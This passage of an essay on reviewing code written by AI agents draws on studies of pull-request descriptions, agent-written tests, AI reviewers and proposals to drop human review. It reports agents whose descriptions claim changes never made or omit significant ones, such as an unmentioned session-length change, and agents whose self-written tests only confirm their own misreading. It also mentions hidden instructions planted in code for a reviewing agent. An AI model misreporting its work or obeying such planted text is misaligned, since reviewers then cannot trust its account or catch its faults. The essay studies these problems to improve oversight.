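At least five developers took a shortcut by treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did. One said they just look at the plan and "don't care what it does in between". This would miss anything the agent added after the person accepted the plan, including the session line, and any sensible step that the agent carried out badly. People do seem to look critically at plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them, but even a carefully checked plan only describes the work before the agent does it.

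Others relied on passing tests, because test results are easier to read than code. They would miss any fault in behavior that no test covers, and any test that expects the wrong result.

Skimming was also common. Before sending code on, one developer looked at the name and inputs of each function and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. This is a good way to notice unnecessary functions, but it won't reveal a wrong value inside a function the code needs. It would also miss the session line, which isn't in a function.

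Some developers deferred to the agent in unfamiliar areas. One who didn't know a library described the reaction as "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Suppose the email library in the password-reset change saves a copy of every message, including the reset links, in a log that all employees can read. A developer who knew the library might turn this off, but one who deferred to the agent wouldn't know to ask about it.

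Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their outputs agreed. This is better than using one agent, but both can misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But the shortcuts can all fail on the same change. Session length isn't in the plan, the tests pass, skimming the functions misses the settings file, and a developer who doesn't know the login system assumes the agent had a reason. Someone who used all four could feel they had checked the change in several ways and still approve the line.

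### How often do descriptions misstate the code?

Serious mismatches between an agent's description and its code seem uncommon, but how common they are varies a lot between products. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 closed pull requests from the AIDev dataset.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged as serious mismatches |
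|---|---:|---:|
| Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) |
| Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) |
| Total | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) |

The researchers flagged pull requests with a score based on three rough comparisons: whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentions were changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. Two of the researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand and found that the score had missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and that 26% of the pull requests it flagged weren't clear mismatches. The true rate could therefore be well above 1.7%.

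The score also doesn't show whether a description leaves out one important line. If the agent described the reset page, the email, the one-time links and the tests but not the 30-day sessions, its description would probably still score well.

Gong and colleagues then classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or placeholder text. Omissions are probably more dangerous than false claims, because a reviewer who looks for a promised change may notice that it's missing, but the description gives them no reason to look for a change it doesn't mention.

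Many of Copilot's mismatches may come from unfinished work. Copilot often opened its pull request before doing the task, so a description of the planned work could remain after the attempt failed. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Projects merged only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests.

This also affects the study's main result, that projects merged 28.3% of flagged pull requests but 80.0% of the rest. Without Copilot's pull requests, the figures are about 62% and 82%. The researchers still found a link between mismatches and rejection after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. They suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust, but reviewers may also have rejected the code because it was incomplete or wrong.

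A description is still useful as a statement of what the agent was trying to do. A reviewer could compare it with the list of changed files and ask about any file it doesn't explain. In the password-reset example, they would find the settings file without reading the other five first. This comparison wouldn't help if the description gave a plausible but false reason for the new session length.

### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

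A test can be based on the same misunderstanding that caused the fault in the code. Suppose a developer asks for one-time links, meaning links that stop working after one use. The agent takes "one-time" to mean that each request should produce a different link, so it writes code that creates a new link every time but never cancels an old one. It then writes a test that requests two links and confirms that they differ.

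The test passes, but anyone who finds an old reset email can use its link to take over the account. A person who understood the request would have tested using the same link twice. The agent didn't write that test for the same reason it didn't write code to cancel used links.

A test can even make a mistake harder to correct. If the agent had decided that sessions should last 30 days, it could have written a test that requires this. A developer who later restored the 30-minute limit would see that test fail and might think they had broken something.

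How much a passing test shows therefore depends on who chose its expected results. Tests that existed before the task, and that the agent didn't alter, are evidence that older features still work. Tests whose expected results a person chose in advance can reveal that the agent misread the request. Tests whose expected results the agent chose itself mostly show that the code does what the agent intended, though they can still catch crashes and careless mistakes.

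One of the interviewed developers agreed on the test cases with the agent, which gives a person some say in what the tests expect.

Reviewers seem less willing to rely on tests when an AI wrote the code. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 41.0% said that tests covering the risky behavior were what most often convinced them to approve a person's pull request, but only 23.8% said so for an AI's. Yet more of them said they run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic in an AI's pull request (65.0%) than in a person's (52.1%). Reviewers can reasonably use tests to investigate a change without treating them as the final answer. The survey doesn't show that AI-written tests are less reliable.

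*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, quotes a respondent who used to glance over added tests but now examines them closely because AI often "tests tautologies". A tautological test can't fail for any interesting reason. For example, it might set the session length to 30 days and then confirm that it is 30 days.

### What did people do with a ready-made review?

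An AI reviewer that didn't write the code could avoid some of these problems. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how such a reviewer affects people. In the study, 29 developers reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, in which the researchers had planted problems. The developers did some reviews without AI help and started others from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit or add to. In a third condition, they started from an ideal review that identified every planted problem, and the researchers told them that an AI had written it.

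| Result for 24 reviews in each condition | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Ideal review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Problems reported per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. People kept most of its comments but added few of the planted problems it had missed. If they had searched as well as they did alone, and had overlapped with GPT-4 only by chance, they would have reported about 71%. They may have fallen short partly because people and GPT-4 notice the same easy problems. But reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments also tended to stay near the lines it had flagged, while those who worked alone spread out more.

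The extra problems they reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and GPT-4's other findings averaged 1.6. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

The experiment doesn't show that AI reviews are useless for finding serious bugs. Most of the planted problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain but didn't make it give wrong results. The experiment was also small, so its results are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling a person's odds of reporting a planted problem.

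Even ideal AI reviews didn't save people a detectable amount of time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This suggests that they weren't accepting the comments blindly. The reviews didn't change people's confidence either.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they have submitted their own. In the password-reset change, if the AI made four comments on the new page and none on the settings file, a reviewer who saw those comments first might spend the whole review on the page. But if one comment was about the session line, the reviewer would almost certainly look at that line. The value of an AI review therefore depends heavily on how good the AI reviewer is.

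### AI reviewers have improved a lot

Older models often missed issues that human reviewers found. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo, another old model, code that people had already reviewed. It made only about 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. It also made many suggestions of its own, and about 40% of those that the researchers checked were worthwhile.

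In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark of 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later found and fixed. AI agents reviewed the changes without being told that there was a bug, and could search the rest of the project. The best one, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, identified 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

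These percentages can't be compared directly with the 10% for GPT-4 Turbo, because Crupi and colleagues counted every kind of suggestion, including new names for variables, and showed the model one file at a time. But the percentage rose from 47.7% to 71.9% on the same bugs in about five months. Newer models may well do better.

The benchmark also reports that people and the best agent combined would catch 82.1% of the bugs, although it didn't test them working together. By design, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The combined figure adds the half that people caught to the 64.2% of missed bugs that the agent found. This assumes that people with an AI review would still find everything they had found without one, but the experiment with 29 developers gives us reason to doubt that. If people stopped looking for bugs themselves and only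 followed up the agent's comments, the team would catch at most 71.9%.

Even the best agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff alone. On 800 further changes from two large company repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The agents also sometimes accepted a misleading description or code comment.

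A current AI reviewer would have a good chance of catching the session line, which is serious and plainly visible in the diff. But the benchmark is weaker evidence about settings files than about ordinary code, because Yang and colleagues left out comments on files that weren't source code when they collected the bugs people had caught before merging. The benchmark also can't include bugs nobody has found, and its main score doesn't count the wrong or useless comments a person would have to read.

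### What do reviewers ask for?

Reviewers say they want to know whether a person understands the change. Rahman and colleagues asked survey respondents to choose what they would most like to have before starting a review.

| Information supplied with the change | For a person's pull request | For an AI's pull request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| What AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
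| Statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Named maintenance owner | 13.8% | 12.6% |

Respondents treated the last two rows quite differently, although the rows look similar. They were twice as likely to want a statement of responsibility for an AI's change as for a person's, but no more likely to want a named owner. They seem to want somebody who will answer questions about the code, which naming an owner doesn't guarantee.

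In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 66.5% of the same respondents said they wanted an AI's pull request to pass its tests before they review it, and 56.9% said they wanted a clear description. A vague or generic AI-written description was the most common reason to put off a review, chosen by 64.9%.

Even when tests passed, many respondents would still want an explanation, especially for AI-written code. If a change was meant to reorganize code without altering its behavior and the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept a person's version without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI's. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. So if reviewers recognized the password-reset change as security-sensitive, nearly all of them would want an explanation, whoever wrote it. A good first question would be "Why did you change the settings file?"

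In a third of the 171 usable suggestions for a team rule, respondents wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as screenshots for a new page or a plan for undoing a database change. For the password-reset change, a team could ask for a demonstration that a used link no longer works and a list of every setting that changed.

These are preferences, so the survey can't show whether meeting any of them would help reviewers find more defects. An agent can also write a convincing statement of intent. A promise that someone can explain the change is more useful if the reviewer tests it with a question or two.

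### Should agents replace human inspection?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that most code changes no longer need a human reviewer. The paper claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review faster and more cheaply, and that human review of agents' code gives only the appearance of safety because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests. As agents write more code, the queue for human review also grows, and reviewers have less time for each change.

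Under this proposal, a separate agent would review each change. People would step in when the agent was uncertain or when the change exceeded a set risk level. They would still approve changes to regulated code, unusual design decisions and other high-risk work.

The workload argument is strong because each reviewer's load roughly doubled at the company that told its developers to double their output with AI. A ten-minute AI review for $3 is also cheap compared with paying developers for the 10% to 15% of working hours that, according to Monperrus, they spend on review at large organizations.

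The argument about bugs is weaker. Monperrus cites earlier research at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep ones. But when Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 human review threads, about 10% led to a confirmed bug, so people do find bugs, even if most review comments are evidently about other things. Without human reviewers, bug detection in the benchmark projects would fall by at most about 10 percentage points, from 82.1% to 71.9%. That loss could be acceptable in a hobby project to save time, but probably not at a bank.

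Monperrus also accepts that an agent may miss the same kinds of fault that it tends to write, and suggests having several different agents review each change. In the benchmark, the multi-agent setups improved bug detection by up to 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Prompting one agent to explore more improved it by up to 5.8% and cost 10% extra, so adding agents isn't an obvious solution. The paper also acknowledges that there is no complete defense against an attacker who hides instructions for the reviewing agent in the code.

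Deciding which changes need human review is also difficult. Most teams would presumably classify a password-reset feature as high-risk and have a person review it. But if an agent added the same session line while updating the website's footer, the title and most of the diff would suggest a routine change. A person would see the line only if the reviewing agent recognized that this one setting made the whole change risky.

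Besides finding defects, code review spreads knowledge and keeps a team aware of changes. Monperrus argues that agents can also do this by explaining each change on demand and keeping the documentation up to date. Such material could be more useful than a busy colleague's brief comment if someone reads it. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

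Keeping human review may not preserve those conversations either. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues gave feedback a lower priority on AI-written pull requests than on human-written ones. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how their communication had changed, more than a quarter described less teaching or a blunter, more businesslike tone. If the person who invoked the agent only passes the comments on to it, a reviewer has little reason to explain how the project works.

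*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, from the same period, proposes that agents prepare the pull request, add context and help with the review, while people make the main decisions at set points. The aim is to preserve human judgment, accountability and the team's shared understanding. The paper isn't a reply to Monperrus, and neither paper tests its proposal. People would also depend heavily on material the agents had prepared, so the shortcuts the Microsoft interviewees described would still tempt them.

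The two sides are closer than the title *The End of Code Review* suggests. Monperrus would keep human oversight for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given", an exception that could be very large. If the 30-minute limit is an unwritten company policy, the session line falls under this exception, but neither the agent that wrote the line nor the one that reviews it can tell.
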